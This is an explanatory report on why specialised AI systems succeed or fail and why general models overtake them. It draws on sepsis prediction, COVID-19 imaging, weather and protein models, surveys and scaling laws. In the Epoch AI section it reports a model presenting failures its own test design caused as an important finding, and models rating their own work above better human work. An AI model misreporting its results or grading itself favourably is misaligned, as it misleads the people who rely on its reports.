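Most successful specialised systems get little attention. When somebody pays by card, a model at the bank or card network scores the payment for fraud in a fraction of a second, using the amount, the place and the cardholder's usual habits. Banks learn about many of the mistakes within weeks, when customers complain about payments they did not make, and can retrain the model on them. Shops and video services use similar systems to make recommendations, which learn from clicks and purchases almost immediately. Netflix estimated in 2015 that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours people watched. Such systems have existed for decades (Security Pacific was catching fraud with an expert system in the 1980s), and any fair count of specialised AI should include them.

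### What the successes share

Successful specialised systems tend to have a measurable target, plenty of non-text data, quick feedback on errors, stable conditions and a clearly limited task. The table shows which of these features some successes and failures had.

| System | Measurable target | Much non-text data | Quick feedback | Stable conditions | Bounded job | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
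| AlphaFold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Succeeded |
| AIFS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Succeeded |
| Transpara | Yes | Yes | Slow | Mostly | Yes | Succeeded |
| Waymo | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Succeeded on city streets |
| XCON | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Succeeded, costly to maintain |
| Older mammogram software | Yes | Yes | Slow | Mostly | Yes | Failed |
| Watson for Oncology | No | No | No | No | Partly | Failed |
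| BloombergGPT | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | No | Overtaken |
| o1-ioi (programming contests) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Overtaken |

A measurable target and a job with clear limits come closest to distinguishing the systems that worked from Watson. Doctors could not agree on the right cancer treatment, so IBM had no standard to measure its product against. Clear limits also let a company stop doing the parts of the job its system does badly. Waymo, for example, stopped using freeways when they proved too hard but kept carrying passengers on city streets.

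The older mammogram software met the same conditions as Transpara and still failed. Its developers had a measurable target but relied on the wrong measurement. Early studies tested whether the software marked the cancers on selected mammograms, which it often did, but high scores on that test did not lead to better results when radiologists used the software in clinics. MASAI instead measured outcomes for the women screened. The conditions in the table therefore make success possible but don't guarantee it.

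Non-text data may protect a specialised system's lead over general models, as a firm's private files might. The developers of general models have far less access to the driving records that Waymo collects, or to large sets of mammograms linked to later diagnoses, than to text. But a specialised system can work without such data, since XCON worked for years with hardly any data of any kind.

Specialised systems can succeed in changing conditions if their developers can keep them up to date. Roads change constantly, as did the computer parts that XCON had to fit together. Digital's programmers had to update XCON's rules by hand, while Waymo's software picks out examples of bad driving from millions of miles a week and uses them to retrain the models. Oncology guidelines change too, but Watson's trainers had no stream of new cases with known right answers to train it on.

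Someone else had often paid for the data as well. Laboratories spent decades filling the Protein Data Bank, and weather services had kept records for decades. IBM had no such archive for Watson, even after buying Truven. Waymo had to collect its own data, which helps explain why it needed more than 15 years and a very rich parent company.

These are famous successes chosen with hindsight, so the pattern is a rough guide. It does fit an independent 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, which finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software flags something in an image. The review treats open-ended diagnosis as a separate kind of task.

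### Replaced by general models, or used by them?

So far the main competition for these systems has come from other specialised systems. AlphaFold 3's rivals include RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Boltz and Chai, as *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* notes, and all of them predict the structures of molecules. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting on a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). If they beat Waymo, one specialised approach to driving will have beaten another. (Waymo says its own tests of such networks fell short of its safety standard, but it has an obvious interest in saying so.)

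General models can also use specialised ones as tools. In 2025 a team led from Stanford described a "Virtual Lab", in which agents built on the general model GPT-4o planned the design of small antibodies against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents chose a set of specialised programs, including a version of AlphaFold that predicted how each antibody would attach to the virus. GPT-4o supplied the plan and the code, and did not need to predict structures itself. Mathematicians divide the work in a similar way when they use Lean to check a general model's proofs.

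In Waymo's taxis the arrangement is reversed, and the specialised system controls the car with input from the Gemini-trained component. One reason is that a car may have only a fraction of a second to react. Waymo has also tested a larger role for general models. In 2024 it built EMMA, a research model based on Gemini that planned the car's path directly from camera images. Waymo (2024) reported several limitations, including that EMMA could handle only short stretches of video, did not use lidar or radar, and needed to run faster. General models have improved a lot since then, so these limits may no longer hold.

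Specialised systems are getting broader within their own fields. AIFS now forecasts waves and sea ice as well as weather, AlphaFold has expanded from proteins to other molecules, and Waymo has merged many of its small models. These systems are still not general, and AIFS can only forecast the weather and the sea. But to replace one of them, a general model would have to match a whole set of related skills. In screening or driving, it would also need a safety record comparable to MASAI's or Waymo's before a hospital or regulator could sensibly accept the change.

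## How much of the failure lies in deployment rather than in the model?

Bad deployment explains a large part of the gap between what vendors of specialised systems promised and what buyers got, but hardly any of general models' lead on tests. It can make a decent model fail, whether specialised or general, so the failures it causes are weak evidence against specialising. In the most carefully measured cases, which come from hospitals, the trouble often began before deployment, when the builders chose what the model should predict and which data it should learn from.

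### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often find sepsis hard to recognise in time. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software more than half of American hospitals use, released a model that uses each patient's record to update a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals switched it on. The model was a fixed formula that weighted the items in a record the same way at every hospital, and it could only score sepsis risk.

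Researchers at the University of Michigan then ran an external validation, which tests a model on patients from a different place or time than those its builders used. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 (7%) of those stays. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases.

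Only 12% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. Examining patients at random would have found one case in every fifteen, so the alerts were slightly less than twice as good as chance. Most of the cases the model caught were ones doctors were already handling. Of the 843 sepsis cases it identified, only 183 were patients whose antibiotics came late, and those were the patients an early warning could have helped.

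Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, well above the 0.63 that the Michigan team measured. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, although hospitals bill in different ways. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when doctors would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and excluded scores from after a clinician had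 intervened.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, given its definition. But a hospital buys an early warning to learn something its doctors don't yet know, so Michigan's definition is more useful. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of this first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

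### Data leakage and site shift

Data leakage happens when a model is trained or tested on information that won't be available when someone needs the prediction. Site shift happens when the patients or working habits at a new hospital differ from those in the model's training data.

A hospital has records of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 developed sepsis. Doctors noticed 80 of these cases and ordered antibiotics. They also ordered antibiotics for 45 of the other 900 patients to treat ordinary infections. A developer trains a model on the records, and it learns only to raise an alert for anyone on antibiotics.

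This model is useless on the ward despite its excellent test results. It catches 80 of the 100 cases, and 80 of its 125 alerts (64%) are correct, but every correct alert arrives after a doctor has already acted. The 20 patients whom the doctors missed get no alert. If testers counted only the alerts that came before treatment, they would find that the model caught no cases.

The developer then sells the model to a cancer hospital, which also has 1,000 patients and 100 cases of sepsis. Its doctors again notice 80 of the cases, but they give antibiotics as a precaution to 400 of the 900 patients without sepsis, because cancer treatment weakens the immune system. The same rule now raises 480 alerts, of which 80 are correct. The share of correct alerts has fallen from 64% to 17%, although nobody has changed the software.

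The first version of Epic's model included antibiotics among its many predictors, so it had a partial form of this leak. It also suffered from site shift. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison across nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients.

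### The COVID-19 models

Between January and early October 2020, researchers published many models for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting how it would progress, from chest X-rays and CT scans. Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis* describes a systematic review of these models, led from the University of Cambridge. The reviewers found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after an initial screening and 62 after a quality check, and judged that none of the 62 models was fit for clinical use.

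Leakage was one of the main flaws. Many teams combined public image collections that already contained images from one another, and these "Frankenstein" datasets included duplicates, as VentureBeat's *Major flaws found in machine learning for COVID-19 diagnosis* describes. If copies of one X-ray are in both the training set and the test set, the model can score well by recognising the picture.

Some teams also used X-rays of children as their examples of healthy lungs. Children were much less likely to have COVID-19, so a model could get nearly every answer right by distinguishing children from adults. In a clinic for adults with coughs, it would have classified almost everyone as having COVID-19. Only about one team in five shared its code, which made such mistakes hard for others to find.

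Hospital managers did not cause these failures, since the models were unfit before anybody could deploy them. Narrowness did contribute, as it did to the brittleness of expert systems. A model trained only on X-rays with two labels has no concept of a child, so it uses any difference that separates the two groups. But AlphaFold and the breast-screening software Transpara are just as narrow, and they worked because their builders had better data and independent researchers tested them on new cases. Training a general model further on the Frankenstein datasets could have taught it the same shortcut.

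### What has changed since

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes how the new version learns from a clinical definition of sepsis and how Epic trains it separately on each hospital's past patients. The new version uses a long series of small decision trees instead of the single formula.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Andrew Wong and Singh also worked on the 2021 study. The updated model's area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. It stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting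 sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which an alert catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The middle row shows a deployment problem. If Michigan used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would miss far more than 40% of its cases, and if Emory used Michigan's cut-off of 14, it would get many more false alarms. Each hospital has to set its own cut-off by testing the model on its own patients, but Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them locally.

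Even a fairly good model raises many false alarms when the condition is rare. Of every 1,000 Michigan patients in the study, about 41 had sepsis. The model flagged 25 of them, but it also flagged about 163 (17%) of the other 959. Staff at the four sites would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

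The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, which left out up to 30% of sepsis patients at one site. The hospitals had already switched on the new version when the test began, so its alerts may have prompted some of the antibiotics and cultures that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That would make the results look better than they should, although sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the switch. The study wasn't designed to show whether fewer patients died.

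Epic fixed its model by making it more specialised, with a separate version for each hospital, so the failure of the first version is poor evidence against specialising. The blame lies with the definition Epic chose and with hospitals that didn't check the model. Hospitals have also been slow to switch to the better version. In August 2025, nearly three years after it came out, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

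### What the company surveys can show

For business in general, the evidence consists of interviews and surveys. These are less careful than the sepsis studies, and people quote them with more confidence than they deserve.

*The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, from the policy institute RAND, draws on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers, each with at least five years' experience of building AI. It identifies five causes of failure: people misunderstand or miscommunicate the problem, the organisation lacks the necessary data, it chases the newest technology, it has too little infrastructure to manage data and run models, or the problem is too hard for AI. Only the last is about what AI can do. But the interviewees were builders, and builders tend to blame managers. The developers Gill telephoned about their abandoned expert systems may have done the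 same.

People often cite RAND's report for the claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects, but RAND attributes that figure to "some estimates" and did not measure it. The report's interviews don't compare specialised systems with general ones. Given the interviewees' experience, most of the systems they described were probably specialised.

The 2025 NANDA report does separate deployment failures from model failures, but it states its 95% finding inconsistently. Challapally and colleagues write in one place that 95% of organisations are getting no return, and in another that 95% of enterprise AI solutions fail. These claims differ because a company could have one failed project and one profitable one. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, read the report several times and could not work out where the number came from. He asked NANDA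 to publish its data or retract the report, according to Raynovich (2025) in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*.

Raynovich's rebuttal is his firm's database of more than 130 company projects, all with reported gains. He admits that it collects successes, so it can't give a failure rate. Challapally and colleagues are also more careful than their headline, and describe their figures as "directionally accurate" because they come from interviews. Investors missed that qualification, and Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) describes the market treating the report as an indictment of AI as a whole.

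The report says that over 80% of organisations had explored or piloted a general chatbot, nearly 40% had deployed one, and about 83% of chatbot pilots led to a deployment. For task-specific systems, 20% of organisations reached a pilot and 5% reached deployment, or one pilot in four. These rates are not directly comparable, because a task-specific system counted as deployed only if it had a marked and sustained effect on the business, and the report gives no such condition for chatbots. It says that chatbots mainly help individuals and do little for profits.

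The case of the corporate lawyer who preferred a cheap chatbot to her firm's $50,000 contract tool is more informative, because the vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology. If that was true, the model wasn't the problem, and a good general model can lose most of its value because of the software built around it. She complained that the tool gave rigid summaries with few options, whereas she could steer ChatGPT until she got what she wanted. She still didn't trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts, because it forgot her clients' preferences.

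The report also found that tools companies bought reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools they built in-house. Any mix of those rates would average at least 33%, which is more than one in four, so they must rest on a looser definition of success than the 5% does. They may instead be shares of all deployments, since the report also gives almost the same numbers under the label "% of Deployments", where they add up to 99%. Buying comes out ahead on either reading, but Challapally and colleagues concede that the companies that buy may simply differ from those that build.

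The other surveys combine all kinds of AI. S&P Global (2025) reported that 27% of organisations investing in AI had adopted generative AI organisation-wide, up from 13% a year earlier. According to news reports that year based on the company's survey data, 42% of companies were giving up most of their AI projects before production, up from 17%. Adoption and abandonment can rise together because companies that start more projects will also drop more, and dropping a weak pilot after two months may be good management.

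McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) is the most recent survey, with 1,719 respondents in May and June. Thirty-seven percent said that AI had contributed at least something to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025, although the share of organisations scaling up AI had risen from 38% to 44%. Eight in ten said it had made them more productive. These are respondents' own impressions, and few employees are in a position to know how AI affected their company's profit.

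McKinsey distinguishes chatbots, agents and coding agents, but not specialised systems from general ones. Chatbots were the most widely scaled, at 47%, so much of the AI that had no visible effect on profits was probably general. About 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit. Nearly three-quarters of that group had fundamentally redesigned how they worked, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the idea that deployment is the main obstacle, though companies already making money from AI have more reason to reorganise around it.

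NANDA's advice to buy may be out of date too. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because coding agents could build it in-house.

### When the organisation is willing

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has tried using general models for its own work. It had good reason to do this well, and its staff know more about AI than almost any ordinary buyer. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research article (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to employees.

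The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to write that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style and still drew a cluttered chart. Epoch had dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and it now partly automates that step.

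A month later, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six newer or rival models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a hired contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also tended to prefer their own work to better work by people, so a company can't yet leave them to check themselves.

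Epoch's test avoided most of the usual deployment problems, since nobody resisted the technology and the tasks came with clear standards, but the models still fell short. Poor deployment therefore can't fully explain the failures, even for the best general models of late 2026. The test covers one small employer with unusual work and includes no specialised system. A chart tool built for Epoch's style might have beaten Fable 5.1 on the graphic, but nobody has tried one.

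### Mollick's two views of a company

Wharton's Ethan Mollick asks in his essay *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (2025) whether a company has to understand its own work before AI can do it. The "garbage can" is an old theory of organisations in which decisions result from chance combinations of problems, solutions and decision-makers. Mollick describes a study of companies that mapped how their work really got done and found duplicated effort, unused reports and unofficial ways around official procedures.

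If nobody in a company knows how its work is actually done, nobody can tell the developers of a specialised product, and better engineering won't solve that problem. An agent that follows the written procedure will fail there because the staff don't follow it themselves.

Mollick contrasts this with Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with more computing power tend to beat systems built on human knowledge. If so, an AI agent might not need the map, because a company could define a good result and supply examples, and training would find a way to get there. Mollick compared an agent with hand-written steps to an OpenAI agent trained on results, and preferred the OpenAI agent's spreadsheet. He leaves open which view is right.

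The evidence since then is mixed. Challapally and colleagues found staff using personal AI tools for work at more than 90% of the companies they surveyed, while only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription. Staff had started using general chatbots without anyone first mapping how the companies worked. But the models in Epoch's October test did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. The open-ended tasks included picking up patterns from examples, which an agent would need to do to learn a company's unwritten habits. If the two rounds of the test are comparable, Claude's score rose 17 points in a month, which suggests the weakness may not last.

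Mollick's optimistic case also depends on someone correctly defining a good result. Epic's first sepsis model learned to predict sepsis as defined by billing codes, and an agent trained on the same codes would have learned the same thing, probably faster.

### How much deployment explains

Deployment probably accounts for about half of the shortfall against promises, and more among ordinary business systems than in medicine, though this is a judgement because nobody has measured the share directly. The packaging program at Mary Kay and many of the systems in Gill's survey worked but fell out of use. Better management could have saved some of them, but not Watson for Oncology, the older mammogram software or the COVID-19 models, which gave doctors too little of value however well a hospital ran them. At MD Anderson, auditors found bad purchasing, but the product wasn't ready either.

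That half has little to do with specialising. Most of McKinsey's respondents reported no effect on profit at a time when chatbots were the most widely scaled kind of AI. A company that had bought only general models would also have struggled to get a return.

Deployment can't explain the general models' lead on tests. When GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on questions about company accounts, both models faced the same questions, and the test involved no deployment.

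Deployment may still affect which kind of system people end up using. The second version of Epic's sepsis model needs local training, a locally chosen cut-off and a plan for handling false alarms, and it gives the hospital only a sepsis score. A general model can spread the cost of installation and staff training over many tasks. The cost of testing is harder to spread, since a hospital that wanted a general model to warn of sepsis would still have to test it on its own patients, as Michigan did with Epic's model.

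## Why would general models overtake specialised ones?

General models overtake specialised ones mostly because their developers can spread one very large training budget over every field, while a specialised developer has to recover its costs from one. This works only because fields share skills, such as following a long document or checking a calculation. Another common explanation is Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", which explains why hand-written expertise loses to learning, though people often stretch it to cover comparisons between two systems that both learn. A third is that professional jobs include unusual cases that a narrow system cannot handle. Each explanation fits some of the record but not all of it.

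### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that methods able to use growing amounts of computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results.

Sutton's reasoning starts from the falling price of computing. Researchers tend to design for the computers they have, and when computing power is fixed, the obvious way to improve a system is to add what people know about the problem. Sutton grants that this always helps at first. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computing power becomes available. Search (trying out many possibilities) and learning can both use it, while the built-in knowledge stops helping and can get in the way.

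Many researchers had tried to build human understanding of chess into their programs, but the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching an enormous number of positions. Go followed the same course 20 years later, except that the programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to entrants who used hidden Markov models, which work out statistically which words are most likely to have produced a sound.

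Expert systems fit Sutton's lesson well. But he does not claim that a general model beats a fine-tuned one, and his examples can't show it, because the winners were specialised too. The machine that beat Kasparov could only play chess. The European weather centre's AIFS is just as narrow, and it overtook hand-written equations on many measures.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, accept the bitter lesson but distinguish knowing about a field from focusing on it. They argue that as computing grows, people will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still gain from focusing on proteins. By that reasoning, Harvey's legal model, Tenet, takes the approach that should win, since fine-tuning is a form of learning.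 Harvey's lawyers supplied knowledge through the marking criteria, but they used it to reward good work and left the model to learn how to produce it.

So the lesson cannot explain why GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT. Both models learned from text, and nobody had written rules about finance into either.

Other critics say that built-in knowledge and computing work best together. The forum post *The ‘Bitter Lesson’ is Wrong* gives the example of sorting programs, which use a fast general method for long lists and a different one for short lists. It also cites AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, for combining search with learning, but this is a poor counterexample because Sutton recommends those two methods. Econlib, an economics site, argues that human insight still matters, but that people now use it to guide training, for example by rating a chatbot's answers, instead of programming the intelligence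 directly.

Sutton's examples also took decades to play out, while companies buy software to use for a few years. XCON saved Digital money for years with hand-written rules, and a buyer who needs a system until 2029 can reasonably ignore which approach will win by 2050. This objection is weaker for language models, where hand-built additions such as Medprompt and o1-ioi's selection software have quickly become outdated.

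### Shared skills

A lawyer reading a contract and an accountant reading a balance sheet both have to follow references between pages, notice exceptions and do arithmetic. If training in one field improves these abilities in others, which researchers call transfer, a model trained in many fields gets useful practice from all of them.

A recent example comes from Surge AI, which sells training data. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and calendars, none of them about software. They then tested it on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 problems from real software projects. Its score rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, or from about 150 problems solved to about 192. The trained model ran formal tests on its code in 73% of attempts, up from 38%, and its changes added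 about a quarter as many lines as before. It seems to have learned to check its work, which is useful in both office work and programming.

The result has some weaknesses. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, so it must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved. Ritchie and colleagues trained only one model, once. They first had it imitate 3,000 attempts at the office tasks by another model, Kimi K2.6, so some of the improvement may come from copying how Kimi works.

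Transfer from mathematics and programming to the professions looks weaker. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open-weight models, mostly small, with the models they were built from. Those trained on mathematics gained 4.8 points on programming tests, and those trained on programming gained 15.4 points on mathematics. But models trained on mathematics, programming or both scored 0.3 points lower on a group of tests that includes medicine, law and finance. Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming share strict step-by-step reasoning, while a legal question may depend on weighing ambiguous documents.

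*How code helps different tasks?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from fine-tuning six small models on programming examples alone. Every model's average score on five question-answering tests, covering science, finance, law and medicine, rose by between 0.6 and 2.9 points. All six improved on both science tests, but two scored lower on the legal test, so a developer could not rely on programming examples to teach law.

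*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared training on one area with training on a mixture. The researchers took 3,000 training examples from each of six areas: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables. They trained one copy of a model on each set and another on all 18,000 examples. The mixed copy matched or beat the single-area copies, so training on the other five areas did no visible harm.

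The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training examples came from other areas, but it improved in the other three areas mainly when trained on their own examples. Cheng and colleagues think this is because pretraining had included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so practice in any kind of reasoning helped the model use what it had learned. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with mathematics gaining from every kind of training and logic and puzzles gaining mainly from their own.

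A model concentrated on one field can still beat a more general model in that field. Cheng and colleagues' larger model, trained on their mixture, outscored its rivals on average across 17 tests. But it scored 34.9% on a hard mathematics contest, while a rival that had concentrated on mathematics scored 47.5%. Training in one field can also make a model worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training often lowered programming scores, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found.

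Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialists by citing negative transfer and the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method works best on every problem. The theorem is a weaker argument than it sounds, because it covers all conceivable problems, including ones with no pattern at all, and the jobs people pay for have much more in common than those problems do.

Shared skills explain least where the data is not text. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, time series and protein structures, and found that language models had not generally replaced specialised ones. Language models did well when there were very few examples to learn from. But in one experiment, describing the same graph in different words changed a model's accuracy by between 5 and 62 points, depending on the task. Protein researchers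 who had tried treating proteins as strings of letters went back to giving their models information about the proteins' shape. One person chose the papers, so another reviewer might have included different ones.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow. The best known comes from a DeepMind team, which fitted it to more than 400 language models in 2022:

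*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*L* is the model's average error in predicting the next token, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. *E* is the error that remains however large the model gets, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the avoidable error from too small a model and too little text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted values as *A* ≈ 406.4, *B* ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28.

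Because α and β are small, each further improvement takes many more parameters and much more text than the last. Halving the model-size term takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the text term takes about 12 times as much text. BloombergGPT had 50 billion parameters and about 700 billion tokens, so the formula gives it an avoidable error of 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29. A model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text would need about 100 times the computing, and its avoidable error would be 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14, about half of BloombergGPT's.

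These figures are rough. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling: a replication attempt* re-estimated the formula and found that the original constants did not hold up, but the resulting advice to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter did. The formula also covers only how well a model predicts text, and halving the avoidable error in prediction does not necessarily halve the number of mistakes the model makes in a contract.

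By the formula, a model trained only on Bloomberg's 363 billion tokens of financial text would need about 4.3 trillion tokens to halve its text term, far more than Bloomberg could find. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) explains that repeating the same text helps less each time. A large specialised model therefore needs general text too.

General text can stand in for some of the missing specialist text. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) compared models trained only on code in the programming language Python with models that had first read other text, and measured how much extra Python the earlier reading was worth:

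*T* = *k* × *F*ᵅ × *N*ᵝ

Here *T* is the extra Python, *F* is the Python the model actually trained on, *N* is the number of parameters and *k* is a constant. For models first trained on a mixture of ordinary text and other code, α was 0.096 and β was 0.38. A model ten times larger therefore got about 2.4 times as much benefit from that earlier training, while ten times as much Python raised the benefit by only a quarter.

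For a model of a given size, general pretraining is worth a nearly fixed amount of specialist data, so it helps a lot in a field with little data of its own and only slightly in a field with a lot. The formula holds only when specialist data is scarce, and the experiment covered only code. But the result fits the cases in which general models did worst, such as weather forecasting, where weather services had decades of records to train on and did not need pretraining on English text.

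### Shared cost

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. According to Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median correlation between models' rankings on two tests is 0.79 when the tests come from the same field and 0.68 when they come from different fields (1 would mean identical rankings). This could be because the tests draw on shared skills, or because some developers can afford to train for every field separately.

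Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out these two possibilities and finds slight evidence for the second, based on models released in 2025 or earlier. One underlying factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. The next factor mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were strong at long computer tasks and weaker at advanced mathematics and video. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the gains did not fully carry over to other tasks.

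Even if every field needs separate training, general developers can still win because they pay only once for the training that all fields share. In an invented example, a model good enough to sell needs $1 billion of training in language, reasoning and general knowledge, plus $10 million of training in each field where it will work. A general developer serving fifty fields spends the $1 billion only once.

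| Who builds the model | Common training, per field | Field training | Total per field |
|---|---|---|---|
| General developer serving fifty fields | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Specialist starting from scratch | $1 billion | $10 million | $1.01 billion |
| Specialist starting from an open-weight model | Free | $10 million | $10 million |

A specialist that starts from scratch with the same $30 million can afford only 2% of the common training. By the scaling formula, that leaves nearly twice the avoidable error, and $10 million spent on financial or medical text is unlikely to make up for it. This is roughly what happened to BloombergGPT.

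Starting from an open-weight model lets a specialist spend less per field than a general developer, rather than more, because someone else has already paid for the common training. Harvey's training took about 9,000 chip-days and BloombergGPT's about 27,000, yet Harvey's model was far more capable. The chip-day comparison is rough because the chips were of different generations.

Specialising can be cheaper still if many specialists share one base. *Learn from Weaknesses* (2026) describes a small model that operates desktop programs. Each program, such as a spreadsheet or an email client, has its own adapter, a small set of added parameters that the software switches on when needed. The fifty specialists in the example could become fifty adapters on one model.

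The general developer's remaining advantage is a newer model. If it spends $3 billion on its next round of common training while the best open-weight model still represents $1 billion, the formula gives it about 15% less avoidable error. The specialist leads only if $10 million of field training reduces avoidable error by more than that. This is the lead-time calculation in terms of money. The specialist also depends on the open-weight developer continuing to give its models away.

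Sharing training between fields saves a developer money only if the fields have expensive training in common, and forecasting air pressure has little in common with writing emails. Shared cost therefore does not explain why Google DeepMind, which builds the general model Gemini and has an enormous budget, built AlphaFold and its weather models as separate systems.

### The edges of a job

A hypothetical letting agency buys a system that sorts tenants' repair requests and books plumbers and electricians. A tenant writes that the boiler is out again and that her mother's oxygen machine keeps tripping the socket. The system books a heating engineer for Thursday and an electrician for Friday. Anyone in the office would have called an electrician at once, because they know what an oxygen machine is for. The system's designers didn't think to include that knowledge because it isn't about repairs.

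Suppose a request takes ten steps. A specialised system gets each of the eight routine steps right 99% of the time but each of the two unusual ones only 50% of the time, so it completes 23% of requests without a mistake. A general model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 60%, although it is worse at the routine steps. If a member of staff reliably handles the two unusual steps, the specialised system gets all eight routine steps right 92% of the time and the general model 66%. The better choice therefore depends on whether a person handles the unusual steps.

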